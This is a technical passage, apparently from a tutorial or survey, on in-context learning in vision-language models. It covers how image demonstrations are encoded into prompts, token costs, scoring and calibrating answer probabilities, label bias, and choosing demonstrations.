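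Order sensitivity carries over to images. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) reordered the three or four image demonstrations given to small vision-language models. One model described the same face as a blonde man under one order and a blonde woman under another. Similarly, *SMMILE* (2025) found a bias towards the most recent demonstrations with medical images. To reduce order sensitivity, Cheng and colleagues gave all the demonstrations the same starting position and stopped the model from relating them to one another directly. This made predictions more consistent in all 24 cases they tested, which included reordered answer options and images, but average accuracy fell in 18 of them.

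A model can be consistent without being Bayesian. A model that ignored its demonstrations would be perfectly consistent, and so would one that copied the most common label. According to studies reviewed in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, copying and majority voting may account for some of the apparent gains from image demonstrations. In the coloured-shapes example, after two red squares labelled "dax", majority voting would label the blue circle "dax", while the Bayesian calculation gives "wug" a probability of 0.878.

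With real pictures, that reference figure would depend on how well the model recognises them. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the red square being a square and 0.2 to its being a circle. The shape rule then gives the label dax a probability of $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$ instead of 0.1, and a single demonstration raises the probability of the colour rule to 0.597 instead of 0.794. A model that updated less than the textbook calculation predicts might therefore be updating correctly, given its uncertainty about the shape, and an experimenter would have to measure its perception separately to check. Testing the martingale property avoids part of this problem because it compares the model's predictions with one another. A vision-language model cannot generate new pictures to continue the dataset, but an experimenter could supply an unlabelled red square, let the model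 label it many times, and check whether its average answer for the blue circle had changed.

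## Building the prompt from images and text

Software must turn the user's image files and text strings into one sequence that the model can process. How it does this can change $p_\theta(y \mid x, S)$ even when the demonstrations stay the same.

In a two-shot prompt from the coloured shapes, the first demonstration is a red square named dax, the second is a blue square named wug, and the query is the blue circle. The two squares have different names, which rules out naming by shape, so the answer should be wug. Each picture is 512 by 512 pixels and comes with the question "What is this?"

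### From image files to visual tokens

The *vision encoder* is a network that cuts a picture into small square patches and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. A layer called the connector then converts these vectors into a form the language model accepts. Hao, Song and colleagues (2022) use that name in *Language Models are General-Purpose Interfaces*, where they found that a single linear map and a small feed-forward network both worked well.

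*Qwen3.8 27B Vision*, a repository holding the image-processing part of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B, lists the sizes. Each patch is 16 pixels wide, so a 512 × 512 picture has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, each with a vector of 1,152 numbers. The connector joins the four vectors in each 2 × 2 block of patches into one list of 4,608 numbers, then maps it to 5,120 numbers, the width of the language model's word vectors. The resulting 256 vectors are the picture's *visual tokens*. They take up positions in the sequence as words do, but they don't correspond to entries in the vocabulary.

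The encoder processes each picture separately, so the red square gets the same visual tokens regardless of the question or the other demonstrations in the prompt.

### The sequence and its factorisation

Write $E$ for the vision encoder, $C$ for the connector and $V_i = C(E(v_i))$ for the visual tokens of image $v_i$. The software splits the text into ordinary tokens and places everything in order:

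$$(V_1, q_1, a_1, \; V_2, q_2, a_2, \; V, q).$$

Here $a_1$ is "dax" and $a_2$ is "wug". The sequence stops where the query's answer should go. With the images written as visual tokens, the token-by-token product for the answer becomes

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, S) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\theta(y_\ell \mid V_1, q_1, a_1, V_2, q_2, a_2, V, q, y_1, \ldots, y_{\ell-1}).$$

At each step the language model produces a vector $h$ and uses it to score every vocabulary entry $t$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p(t) = \exp(w_t \cdot h) / \sum_{t'} \exp(w_{t'} \cdot h)$, where $w_t$ is the vector of output weights for $t$. Suppose the answer "wug" consists of two tokens, "w" and "ug", followed by an end marker. If the three steps have probabilities 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99, the whole answer has probability 0.873, their product. The end marker's probability is included because without the marker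 the string could continue into "wug-like shape" or a full sentence.

*UniICL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conditional distribution for models that can also generate images. The answer comes from a shared space of text and images, and the query's instruction determines whether it is text or an image.

The three pictures supply 768 visual tokens, while the questions and answers add a few dozen at most, so over 90% of the prompt's tokens come from the pictures.

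### How the query gets at earlier images

In the sequence above, the visual tokens sit among the words. The language model processes both with *self-attention*, which lets each position take in information from other positions. A mask restricts this to earlier positions. The query comes last, so at every self-attention layer it has direct access to all 256 visual tokens of the red square and all 256 of the blue square. The model could in principle compare the circle's blue with the second square's blue patch by patch.

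*Frozen* used this design in 2021 with only two visual tokens per picture, while current Qwen models use it with hundreds or thousands. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that also takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them at the visual tokens' positions in the first three layers of the language model. This supplies finer visual detail without lengthening the sequence.

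Flamingo used *cross-attention* instead. Its pictures stay outside the text sequence, which has only a marker where each one belongs. Alayrac and colleagues compressed each picture to 64 visual tokens and inserted new layers into a frozen language model, through which the text positions take in visual information. For a text position $t$ with vector $h_t$, such a layer computes

$$h_t' = h_t + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}(h_t, V_{\phi(t)}),$$

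where $\phi(t)$ is the most recent image before $t$. The gate $\alpha$ starts at zero, so at the start of training the model behaves exactly like the original language model.

With this mask, the query's text has direct access only to the blue circle. Information about the red square can reach it only through the words that followed the square. The positions of "What is this? dax" attend to the red square, and the query's text then attends to those positions through ordinary self-attention. The model therefore has to encode the square's colour and shape in a few vectors before the query arrives. Alayrac and colleagues credit the limit of one directly accessible image per word for Flamingo's ability to use more demonstrations than its training sequences had images. In their tests, the restriction also worked better than direct access to all earlier images.

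Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision (2024) kept cross-attention, with a cross-attention layer after every four layers of the language model. Its released code uses nearly the same mask, except that when several images appear in a row, the text after them can attend to all of them. Meta's next series, Llama 4, moved the visual tokens into the main sequence.

| | Visual tokens in the sequence | Cross-attention with Flamingo's mask |
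|---|---|---|
| Query's access to earlier images | Direct, to every visual token | Indirect, through the text after each image |
| Room each image takes in the text sequence | Hundreds of positions or more | One marker |

Direct access makes a detailed comparison possible, but whether a model makes one depends on its training.

### Training on several images at once

*Interleaved* documents, such as web pages and books that mix pictures with text, show a model earlier pictures that help to predict later text, which single captioned images never do. The Qwen Team first trained only Qwen3-VL's connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar data. They then trained all the weights on about a trillion tokens, including interleaved documents. For books, they merged consecutive pages into sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and removed stretches that had no pictures or whose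 text had little to do with the pictures.

*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) shows the effect in captioning experiments with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Of the three models trained on interleaved data, Idefics2 and OpenFlamingo improved with more demonstrations, and LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave stayed roughly level. Models trained on single image-text pairs got worse, and LLaVA v1.5's score fell to zero with eight or more demonstrations.

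That last collapse may have happened because the prompt no longer fit in the context window. LLaVA v1.5 uses 576 visual tokens per image, so eight demonstrations and a query need 5,184 tokens for the images alone, and its language model has a window of 4,096. The models also differ in their language models and in the amount of training data, so interleaving may not account for the whole difference between them. A contrast among the pair-trained models suggests that the language model matters: InstructBLIP levelled off at eight demonstrations when it used Flan-T5 but kept declining when it used Vicuna. Flan-T5's text training included few-shot prompts, and the researchers suspect that some of that skill carried over to images.

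Instruction tuning, the later stage of training on requests and suitable replies, can make a model worse at using demonstrations. The cleanest evidence comes from Idefics2, which dos Santos and colleagues tested before and after this stage. The tuned version was much better than the untuned one with no demonstrations, but with many it scored about 20 points lower on CIDEr-D, a measure of how closely a caption matches human ones. Tuning also changed the model's attention, which after the first layer gave little weight to the middle of the prompt, where most of the demonstrations were. CIDEr-D rewards matching wording, so part of the gap may come from the tuned model keeping its own caption style, though that would still be a failure to follow the demonstrations. The result concerns one small model from 2024 and doesn't show how instruction tuning affects current ones.

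Instruction tuning need not have this effect if its data contain demonstrations. Doveh, Perek and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multimodal In-Context Learning for Vision & Language Models*, built training conversations in which every turn has its own image, question and answer, and all the turns share something, such as being questions about colour. They computed the loss on the answers only:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_\theta\big(a_i \mid v_i, q_i, \{(v_j, q_j, a_j)\}_{j<i}\big).$$

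The first term trains zero-shot answering, the second trains one-shot answering, and so on up to $K-1$ shots. Together, these terms are the log loss of the conditional predictive distribution, much like the loss Müller and colleagues used to train their networks. Across the researchers' benchmarks, the method beat the strongest existing model by 11.3% on average. Some of those benchmarks were held-out portions of the training sources, which probably inflates the average.

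Xu and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 by training on about 767,000 episodes of eight demonstrations each. They attribute most of their gains to how they assembled the episodes.

### What the images cost in context

If an image takes $m$ tokens and the text around it takes about 30, a K-shot prompt needs

$$(K + 1)(m + 30)$$

tokens, where the extra one is the query. The companies document $m$ for their current models. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude uses one token for every 28 × 28 pixels, rounding up along each side, so a 1000 × 1000 image costs 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. OpenAI counts patches of 32 × 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra and multiplies by 1.2. Google's *Media resolution* guide gives approximate token counts for Gemini 4 at each setting, whatever the size of the picture. For Qwen3.8, each visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels.

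| Model and image | Tokens per image | 4 shots | 32 shots | 256 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 200 × 200 | 64 | 470 | 3,102 | 24,158 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 1000 × 1000 | 1,296 | 6,630 | 43,758 | 340,782 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1024 × 1024 | 1,229 | 6,295 | 41,547 | 323,563 |
| Gemini 4, low setting | 280 | 1,550 | 10,230 | 79,670 |
| Gemini 4, default setting | 1,120 | 5,750 | 37,950 | 295,550 |
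| Qwen3.8-27B, 1024 × 1024 | 1,024 | 5,270 | 34,782 | 270,878 |

A four-shot prompt fits easily into any of these models, but whether a 256-shot prompt fits depends on image resolution. Qwen's instructions for running Qwen3.8-27B set the context length to 262,144 tokens. At 1,024 tokens per image, the 256 demonstration images alone would fill it, leaving no room for the query. At 512 × 512 pixels, the same prompt needs only 73,502 tokens.

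At Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, the 1000 × 1000 prompts cost about 3 cents, 18 cents and $1.36 per query. A fixed support set can be cheaper. The computation for the demonstrations doesn't depend on the query that follows them, so software can store it and reuse it for each new query. That saving mostly disappears if every query gets its own demonstrations.

Providers also limit the number of images per request. Anthropic accepts up to 100 for models with a 200,000-token context and 600 for its other models, while OpenAI accepts up to 1,500. Even within these limits, accuracy can fall as shots are added.

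### Faults in the prompt and how they show

Many poor results come from how the software assembled the prompt. The outputs below are invented examples of typical symptoms. Most are for the blue circle, whose correct answer is "wug".

| Fault | Possible output |
|---|---|
| The marker that opens the model's reply is missing | More of the user's question: "And what colour is it?" |
| A model without chat training has no stopping rule | "wug", then an invented picture, question and answer |
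| One turn holds everything, with no clear final request | "The first is a dax, the second is a wug and the third is a wug." |
| All images come first, without labels | "dax", the name of another picture |
| The software shrank the image too far | A fluent but wrong reading of small print or a dial |
| Demonstrations give names, but the query asks for an option letter | "wug" instead of "B" |

**Chat template.** A chat template is a pattern of markers that separates the user's text from the model's reply. Each model family has its own, and a prompt with another family's markers is unlike anything in the model's training data. Models without instruction tuning have no such pattern and do best with a plain sequence. When dos Santos and colleagues replaced a plain template with a wordier one that began by introducing "an intelligent image captioning bot", the untuned Idefics2 and OpenFlamingo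 did worse. Adding demonstrations closed the gap for Idefics2 but not for OpenFlamingo. The instruction-tuned models scored about the same with either template.

Demonstrations can be spread over several turns or placed in one. With several turns, each demonstration's answer appears where the model's own replies normally go, as in Doveh and colleagues' training data, and the next reply tends to take the same form. With a single turn, the demonstrations are all part of the user's message, and the prompt has to state that only the last picture needs an answer. Claude has access to images from earlier turns, but if an application resends only the text of a multi-turn conversation, the model will get the labels without their pictures, and its answers may then follow the most common label.

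**Position of the images.** If all the pictures come before the text, the model has to count to match each answer to its picture. Short labels such as "Image 1:" make this easier, and Anthropic recommends them for any prompt with several images. This layout is a bigger problem in a model with Flamingo's mask, because all the text can then attend directly only to the last picture.

In *What Factors Affect Multi-Modal In-Context Learning?*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the order within each demonstration and found that putting the image before its question and answer worked best. One alternative put the answer before its image, which is a poor way to show how answers depend on images because the causal mask prevents the answer from drawing on a later image. They also found that an instruction at the start of the prompt helped consistently, while instructions after or inside the demonstrations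 generally lowered scores. Removing the separators between inputs and outputs made little difference, perhaps because the switch from image to text already marks the boundary. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the findings are sensible defaults to check on a newer model.

**Resolution.** Services often shrink large images without notice. On Claude models before version 4.7, a 3840 × 2160 photograph becomes 1456 × 819, which reduces 20-pixel-high digits on a meter to less than 8 pixels. The model may still give a confident reading. If a close crop of the meter gives a different answer, the resolution is at fault, not the demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, keeps the original size by default, so a 4000 × 3000 phone photograph uses 14,100 tokens, and a four-shot prompt of such photographs uses over 70,000.

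Google lets users set the resolution of each image separately. Using the low setting for 32 demonstrations and the default for only the query reduces the Gemini prompt from 37,950 tokens to 11,070. This reduction isn't worthwhile if the detail that determines the label is too small to see in the low-resolution demonstrations.

A sudden jump in the token count may also mean that the service is processing an image as text. In the forum post *Gpt-5.4-mini*, an OpenAI customer reported being billed for about 66,000 tokens for a single screenshot that should have used about 2,400. The larger number is roughly the count expected if the service had read the image file's encoded characters as text. OpenAI had not confirmed this explanation, but comparing the billed count with the expected count is a quick check.

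**Answer format.** Demonstrations specify an answer format as well as a task, and that format can conflict with the query's instruction. Suppose the query offers "A: dax, B: wug" and asks for a letter, but the demonstrations answer with names. If the picture shows a wug, a model that answers "wug" has identified it correctly but scores zero under exact matching. An evaluator who looks only at accuracy would conclude that the model hadn't learned the task.

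*ContextNav* (Fu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) treats such mismatches as noise and uses a model to rewrite the text of each retrieved demonstration in the form of the query. The complete system improved results by 16.8% on average, against 7.6% for the best earlier method, but it also filters out irrelevant demonstrations, so the gain can't be attributed to rewriting alone. For a support set written by hand, it is enough to use one question wording and one answer form throughout, and to read a few raw outputs before computing any score.

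## Reading out and scoring the answer distribution

Given the two-shot prompt that ends with the blue circle, software usually prints one answer and discards the other probabilities. To recover and score $p_\theta(y \mid x, S)$, an evaluator has to decide which strings count as answers, compute the probability of each, and choose a scoring method.

### Scoring listed labels

The easiest case is a short list of labels, each one token long. Suppose the labels are "wug" and "dax", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. The other 0.40 goes to other tokens, such as "blue" or "The". The *candidate mass* is the total probability of the listed labels, $M = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60$. Dividing each label's probability by $M$ gives rescaled probabilities of 0.75 for "wug" and 0.25 for "dax".

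If the shape really is a wug, the log loss is 1.152 bits, which splits into two parts:

$$-\log_2 0.45 = \underbrace{-\log_2 0.75}_{0.415} \; + \; \underbrace{\left(-\log_2 0.60\right)}_{0.737}.$$

The model loses 0.415 bits by giving probability to wrong labels in the list and 0.737 bits by giving it to strings outside the list. Chlon and colleagues prove that, in general, the extra log loss is $\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \tilde q) - \log M$, where $b$ is a reference distribution over the candidates and $\tilde q$ is the model's rescaled distribution.

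Reporting both parts is useful because they can change separately. Suppose two more demonstrations raise the candidate mass to 0.98 but leave the odds between the labels at three to one. The loss drops to 0.444 bits, although the model is no better at telling a wug from a dax. The rescaled probabilities alone would not show any change. The mass outside the candidate list can also include correct replies, such as those starting with "Wug" or "It's a wug", and the evaluator can add these variants to the list.

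Some software allows only listed tokens as output, so the answer is always in the right format. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) used this method to make Qwen3-VL-8B answer yes or no. The forced answer looks the same whether the listed tokens had a total probability of 0.99 or 0.01 before the restriction.

### Labels of several tokens

When a label has several tokens, scoring only the first is faster than multiplying the probabilities of all of them, but it cannot distinguish "very positive" from "very negative". *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) arranges the labels in a tree, so that "card_arrived" and "card_declined" share a branch until they differ.

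Each extra token multiplies a label's probability by a number below one, which tends to favour short labels. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) found that a text model sorting questions by topic chose "Health" and "Sports" far too often. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this favours labels whose later tokens are easy to predict. For example, "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", which raises the average for the whole label, and the same model then chose "Business & Finance" too often.

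Their own method also divides by the score that the label gets when the prompt contains no real query. An invented example shows the steps:

| | "wug" | "blicket" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.50 | 0.20, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Product | 0.500 | 0.181 |
| Geometric mean | 0.500 | 0.565 |
| Geometric mean without a real query | 0.350 | 0.514 |
| Ratio of the last two rows | 1.43 | 1.10 |

The geometric mean ranks "blicket" first, although the model gives "wug" nearly three times the probability. Dividing by the baseline returns "wug" to first place. Across eight text datasets with five demonstrations, the method raised the average F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 54.2 to 63.5. It helped most on datasets with many long labels, and it lowered scores on the two datasets with four or five classes.

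The product is still the model's actual probability for the string, but it is a poor estimate of the class's probability because the same class could have had a different name. The ratios in the last row are scores, which need rescaling before anyone can compute a log loss from them. A user who controls the label words can avoid most of these problems by choosing labels with the same number of tokens.

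### When the interface hides probabilities

Many commercial services return text without token probabilities. The evaluator can then run the same prompt $N$ times with ordinary random sampling and count the answers. (At a temperature setting of zero, the software nearly always picks the top token, so repeated runs reveal almost nothing about the distribution.) The standard error of an estimated probability $p$ is

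$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

which for $p = 0.75$ is about 0.10 with 20 samples and 0.04 with 100. Rare answers are a bigger problem for log loss. If all 20 samples are "wug", the estimate for "dax" is zero, and a single true dax makes the loss infinite. Adding half a count to each of the two labels gives "dax" a probability of 0.024 and limits the loss to 5.4 bits.

Free-form answers need to be grouped by meaning before their entropy is computed. Ten samples might contain "wug" four times, "a wug" twice, "It's a wug" once, "dax" twice and "a blue circle" once. The entropy of the raw strings is 2.12 bits, which suggests a very uncertain model. After grouping, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 1.16 bits. *Semantic entropy* automates this by putting two answers in one group if a language model judges that each implies the other. When the interface doesn't expose the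 model's probabilities, the share of samples in each group can serve as its probability, as *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) also measures how far apart the groups are in meaning, so that two nearly synonymous groups count as a small disagreement.

Automatic grouping can fail when the demonstrations determine which answers count as the same. "Labrador" implies "dog" but "dog" does not imply "Labrador", so the two stay separate even if the demonstrations are only about identifying the species. Writing the grouping rule by hand is safer for such tasks.

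Sampling is also the better method when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many current models do. Let $r$ be one piece of reasoning. The distribution of interest averages over all of them:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, S) = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x, S)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, S, r).$$

The token probabilities of a final answer give only $p_\theta(y \mid x, S, r)$ for the reasoning that the model wrote. If three-quarters of the possible reasonings end in "wug" and one-quarter in "dax", the model may still give whichever answer it reaches a probability of 0.99. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found this pattern in several open vision-language models. In their example, a model misreads a length of 2 inches as 3, and its confidence rises as the reasoning approaches the wrong number. With reasoning, token probabilities became worse at ranking correct answers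 above wrong ones, even on benchmarks where accuracy rose. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained about as good at this ranking and often improved. None of their prompts had image demonstrations, but the cause would be the same in a few-shot prompt.

Asking the model to state its confidence takes less compute, but *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of the vision-language models it tested were overconfident; OpenAI's o3 was the exception.

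### Averaging over orders

The order of the demonstrations is usually arbitrary, so the evaluator can average the model's answer probabilities over different orders. Suppose the model gives "wug" a probability of 0.9 with the red square first and 0.5 with the blue square first. If "wug" is right, the losses are 0.152 and 1 bit, with a mean of 0.576. The averaged probability is 0.7, which has a loss of 0.515 bits, so averaging reduces the loss by 0.061 bits. If "dax", the only other answer, is right, averaging lowers the mean loss of 2.161 bits to 1.737, a reduction of 0.424.

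The order-averaging theorem shows that averaging over orders never does worse than single orders do on average. It can do worse than the best order, which loses only 0.152 bits here, but nobody knows in advance which order is best. Four demonstrations have 24 orders, so in practice the evaluator samples a few and runs the model once for each.

Averaging over orders improves the probabilities more than the accuracy. When Chlon and colleagues averaged over eight orders instead of using one, on multiple-choice questions made from school mathematics problems, the text model's log loss fell from 2.225 to 2.157 bits, while its accuracy stayed near 43%. On MMLU, the averaged predictor got 359 questions wrong, and 319 of those were also wrong in every sampled order.

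### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. It sorts predictions into groups $B$ of similar confidence and averages the gap in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_B \frac{n_B}{n}\, \big|\text{accuracy}(B) - \text{confidence}(B)\big|.$$

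Four invented models, each with the same confidence on every two-label query, show how the measures come apart:

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 90% | 0.998 | 0.099 |
| B | 0.80 | 90% | 0.522 | 0.100 |
| C | 0.80 | 80% | 0.722 | 0 |
| D | 0.50 | 50% | 1.000 | 0 |

Overconfidence again nearly doubles the log loss. Each of A's rare mistakes adds about 10 bits, so A does worse even than C, which makes twice as many mistakes. D is perfectly calibrated but useless. The calibration error hardly separates A from B because it is the same for ten points of overconfidence as for ten points of underconfidence. Log loss rewards both accuracy and calibration, so it best matches the goal of estimating $p(y \mid x, S)$ of the three measures, but a few extreme errors can dominate it.

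An average calibration error can also hide a model's tendency to default to one answer. When shown both maps of a dialogue task, the model in *Seeing Is Not Sharing* had an overall calibration error of 0.174, but the error was 0.094 on cases where the true answer was yes and 0.403 where it was no. Some of that difference comes from splitting the cases by true answer, because even a calibrated model that always answers yes will have a large error on the no cases. The difference is still a useful sign that the model leans towards yes.

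Demonstrations tend to improve accuracy more than calibration. Dhar and colleagues found that in text classification, accuracy generally rose with more shots, while calibration error fell only slightly and sometimes rose. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the small model Phi-4-mini had an average calibration error of 25.7 percentage points. Averaging over five orderings of the demonstrations reduced it to 21.4.

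*Temperature scaling* did much better, with an error of 9.1 points. It replaces each probability $p(y)$ with one proportional to $p(y)^{1/T}$. With $T = 2$, for example, 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.634 and 0.366. Fitting $T$ normally requires extra labelled data, but the demonstrations can be used instead. The model predicts each demonstration's answer from the ones before it, and the evaluator chooses the $T$ that gives the known answers the lowest log loss. Dhar and colleagues then trained a small network to predict, from the model's record on the demonstrations, whether its next answer will be right. With this network, the error was 7.2 points on Phi-4-mini and fell from 12.2 to 4.5 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested both methods only on text, but neither method requires text inputs.

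### Bias towards particular labels

Temperature scaling never changes which answer ranks highest, so it cannot remove a preference for one label. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) credits Zhao and colleagues (2021) with describing three such preferences in text models: for labels frequent in the support set, labels near its end, and words common in pretraining.

Zhao and colleagues' correction, *contextual calibration*, keeps the demonstrations and replaces the query with something content-free, such as "N/A". Whatever the model answers then must come from the prompt and its training. Suppose it gives "wug" 0.9 and "dax" 0.1 on the content-free query, and 0.75 and 0.25 on the blue circle. Dividing gives

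$$\frac{0.75}{0.9} = 0.833, \qquad \frac{0.25}{0.1} = 2.5,$$

which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75. The prediction switches to "dax", because the picture had made "wug" less likely than it was with no picture at all. The baseline belongs to one support set. If every query gets its own demonstrations, the evaluator has to measure a new baseline each time.

The content-free method assumes that the right answer to an empty query is an even split, which is doubtful when one class is more common. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) varied the share of positive cases among the medical images they showed to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' share of positive diagnoses rose almost in proportion. The researchers call this a bias, but it would be sensible if the demonstrations were a random sample of patients, since their labels would then be evidence of how common the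 disease is. It is an error if someone has balanced the support set on purpose. The researchers advise matching the label frequencies in the prompt to those expected among the queries. *Batch calibration*, which *TriCalRAG* (2026) compares with the content-free method, estimates the bias from the model's average prediction over many unlabelled queries. This removes the need to invent an empty query, but the average also reflects the true class frequencies, and correcting it to an even split would erase them.

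*Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, by Shen, Szeto and colleagues, has the most direct measurements of calibration in a few-shot vision-language model. They gave GPT-4o-mini four demonstrations and rescaled its probabilities over two labels. For the content-free query, they left out the picture and asked about an arbitrary patient.

| Task | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
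|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma in eye photographs | 78.3%, 78.6% | 19.1, 6.0 |
| Skin cancer | 74.8%, 74.8% | 23.7, 2.7 |
| Fluid around the lungs in X-rays | 66.4%, 68.6% | 28.1, 17.1 |

Errors of 19 to 28 points are large for medical use, and they don't show up in overall accuracy. The correction barely changed accuracy, so most of its effect was on confidence. It is less clear that the improvement came from removing label bias. On the skin images, the plain content-free correction reduced the error only to 22.6. Using a separate baseline for each patient group reduced it to 14.1 but lowered accuracy by ten points, and only a blend of the two reached 2.7. The method's final step also reduces high confidence in general. Even when the empty query gives an even split, a probability of 1 becomes 0.88. Some of the gain may therefore come from a general reduction in confidence, which temperature scaling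 can also provide. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model, and newer models need to be tested separately.

### Exact match and model judges

Most benchmarks score the printed answer, and under exact matching, a model that has learned only the answer format can appear to have learned the content. Suppose a model identifies 70 of 100 pictures correctly with no demonstrations but answers 30 of those in full sentences. It scores 40% on exact match. With four demonstrations it identifies 71 and always answers in one word, so it scores 71%. Format accounts for 30 of the 31 points gained. In the answer distribution, this corresponds to a rise in candidate mass with almost no change in the choice between labels.

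Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *How to Configure Good In-Context Sequence for Visual Question Answering*, count learning the format as one kind of task recognition. In one example from *Mimicking or Reasoning*, exact match marked a correct OpenFlamingo answer wrong because it had two words instead of one. The paper argues that a model judge, which compares meanings instead of strings, would remove much of the apparent few-shot gain.

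Using a judge model to score answers leaves open whether format errors should count. If a program will read the answers, a sentence in place of a part number is a failure, and learning the format is a real improvement. Reporting scores with and without the judge shows how much of the gain comes from learning the format and how much from better answers. Judges also make mistakes. One might accept "parrot" for "macaw" when the demonstrations were meant to teach the more specific name. A judge with demonstrations in its own prompt can also pick up their label bias, which could only inflate the scores in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026).

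Answers from a closed set of labels can be scored without a judge. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* normalises each answer before matching it and uses the same instruction at every number of shots. It also compares results on pictures that fit the model's training priors and pictures that contradict them. Learning the format should help both kinds about equally, so a gain on only one needs another explanation. The study scores one sampled output per query and context, so some of the spread it reports is sampling noise.

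### Predicting many unlabelled queries together

All of these methods treat each query separately. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, instead look for the answers to many unlabelled queries that are most probable together:

$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_M \mid x_1, \ldots, x_M) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} p_\theta\big(y_m \mid x_m, \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i<m}\big).$$

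Each answered query becomes a demonstration for the next, so an answer scores well if it fits with the other answers. Trying every combination of answers is impossible, so the method approximates the search by prompting. The model first answers each query alone. In each later round, it answers every query again, using a random selection of other queries and their latest answers as demonstrations. The method works through any interface that returns text.

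The method risks giving every query the same answer. After a long run of "wug", another "wug" is very probable, so labelling everything "wug" can have a high joint probability. A second version of the method, which fine-tunes the model, adds a term that rewards variety across the answers.

The table gives accuracy for OpenFlamingo without fine-tuning:

| Dataset | No demonstrations | Model's own answers | Correct answers |
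|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 58.0% | 69.0% | 69.1% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 58.4% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| COCO-Number (counting) | 25.6% | 36.8% | 47.1% |
| VizWiz (poor photographs, many unanswerable questions) | 41.6% | 46.7% | 55.8% |

On the first two datasets, demonstrations with correct labels helped no more than demonstrations labelled with the model's own guesses. The natural explanation is that the demonstrations helped the model recognise the task, since they did not give it new information about which label goes with which picture. On counting and VizWiz, correct answers added another nine or ten points. GPT-4o followed the first pattern on 100 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. It scored 76.1% with no demonstrations, 79.0% with its own answers and 79.5% with correct ones.

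The method works only if the model benefits from correct demonstrations and already understands the labels. Without labelled examples, calling every red shape "dax" and every blue one "wug" is as coherent as the reverse, so agreement among the answers cannot show which the user meant.

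## Choosing and ordering the demonstrations

Selecting demonstrations from the candidate pool means choosing the $S$ in $p_\theta(y \mid x, S)$, so two selection rules can produce different predictions from the same weights and query. The 5,994 labelled images in CUB, a benchmark of bird photographs from 200 species, allow about $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ different four-shot prompts, counting order.

Some rules use the same support set for every query. Others choose a set for each query, so the selection step does part of the predicting. For example, if the photographs in the pool most similar to the query all show one species, the prompt already contains a good guess before the model processes the query.

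### Scoring the candidates

Let $z(\cdot)$ be an encoder that turns an image or a text into a vector of length one. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. The usual encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. For a pool of $N$ examples, the main rules treat candidate $i$ as follows:

| Rule | Probability or score of candidate $i$ |
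|---|---|
| Random draw | $1/N$ |
| Label-balanced draw | $1/(C\,n_i)$ |
| Image similarity (RICES) | $z(v) \cdot z(v_i)$ |
| Image and text similarity | $z(v) \cdot z(v_i) + z(q) \cdot z(q_i)$ |
| Measured benefit | $\log p_\theta(a \mid x, \{d_i\}) - \log p_\theta(a \mid x)$ |
| Diversity | $z(v) \cdot z(v_i) - \lambda \max_{j \in S} z(v_i) \cdot z(v_j)$ |

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $n_i$ is the number of pool examples with candidate $i$'s label, $d_i$ is the candidate used as a demonstration, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for repetition.

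Demonstrations drawn at random show the answer format and roughly match the pool's label frequencies. Balancing the draw across labels stops a common label from filling the prompt but hides how common that label is. In *From Introspection to Best Practices*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would decline unanswerable questions. They balanced the pool itself, with 5,000 answerable and 5,000 unanswerable examples, so that the prompts would not simply teach the models to decline everything.

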